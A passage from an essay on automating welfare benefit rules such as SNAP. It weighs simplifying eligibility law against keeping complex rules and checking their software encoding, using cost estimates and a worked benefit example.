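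The quarterly reviews cover 12,000 files a year, which would occupy about 12 full-time reviewers at two hours per file. The second encoding might cost less than expected, since encoding French housing benefit took only about two months, though SNAP's state variations would add work. The spare caseworkers would probably cost the most, and a government that automates to save money will be reluctant to pay for them.

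### Simplifying the law first

A legislature could avoid some of these burdens by simplifying the law. Removing ten of forty yes-or-no conditions cuts the number of possible fact patterns by a factor of 1,024 and the number of three-condition groups from 9,880 to 4,060. Simpler rules also help people who never use the software, such as a mother trying to work out whether to apply. It makes sense to simplify the law before automating it, because automation weakens the pressure to remove awkward exceptions.

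But a simpler rule usually costs somebody money. If the state counted all of the ineligible father's income and rent instead of dividing them, his family's net income would rise from $960 to $1,380. SNAP reduces a household's benefit by 30 cents for each dollar of net income, so the family would lose about $126 a month. If the state ignored both his income and his rent, the family would gain and taxpayers would pay more. The state would also have to explain why a family with a working father got as much as one with no earnings. The present rule is complicated because it is a compromise between these two results.

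Simplification is also slow, and officials may have to apply the old and new rules side by side for years, as they do with the British State Pension. A state that waited for Congress to simplify SNAP before improving its software would leave its current errors in place for an unknown length of time.

Keeping the complicated law and checking it thoroughly has different drawbacks. Reviewers, lawyers and two teams of programmers have to repeat part of their work after every amendment, and the public still can't follow the rules without help. The checks will also miss some faults, most of which will affect the rare households with the most complicated circumstances.

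The two routes work better together, because the checks show which rules most need simplifying. If two competent teams keep encoding a provision differently, or the authorities can't say which of two rules applies to a shared bedroom, the problem is in the law and better software won't fix it. The legislature should rewrite those provisions before a machine applies them. It can reasonably keep a rule like the one that divides the father's rent, which is tedious for a caseworker but clear enough that two teams would probably encode it the same way.
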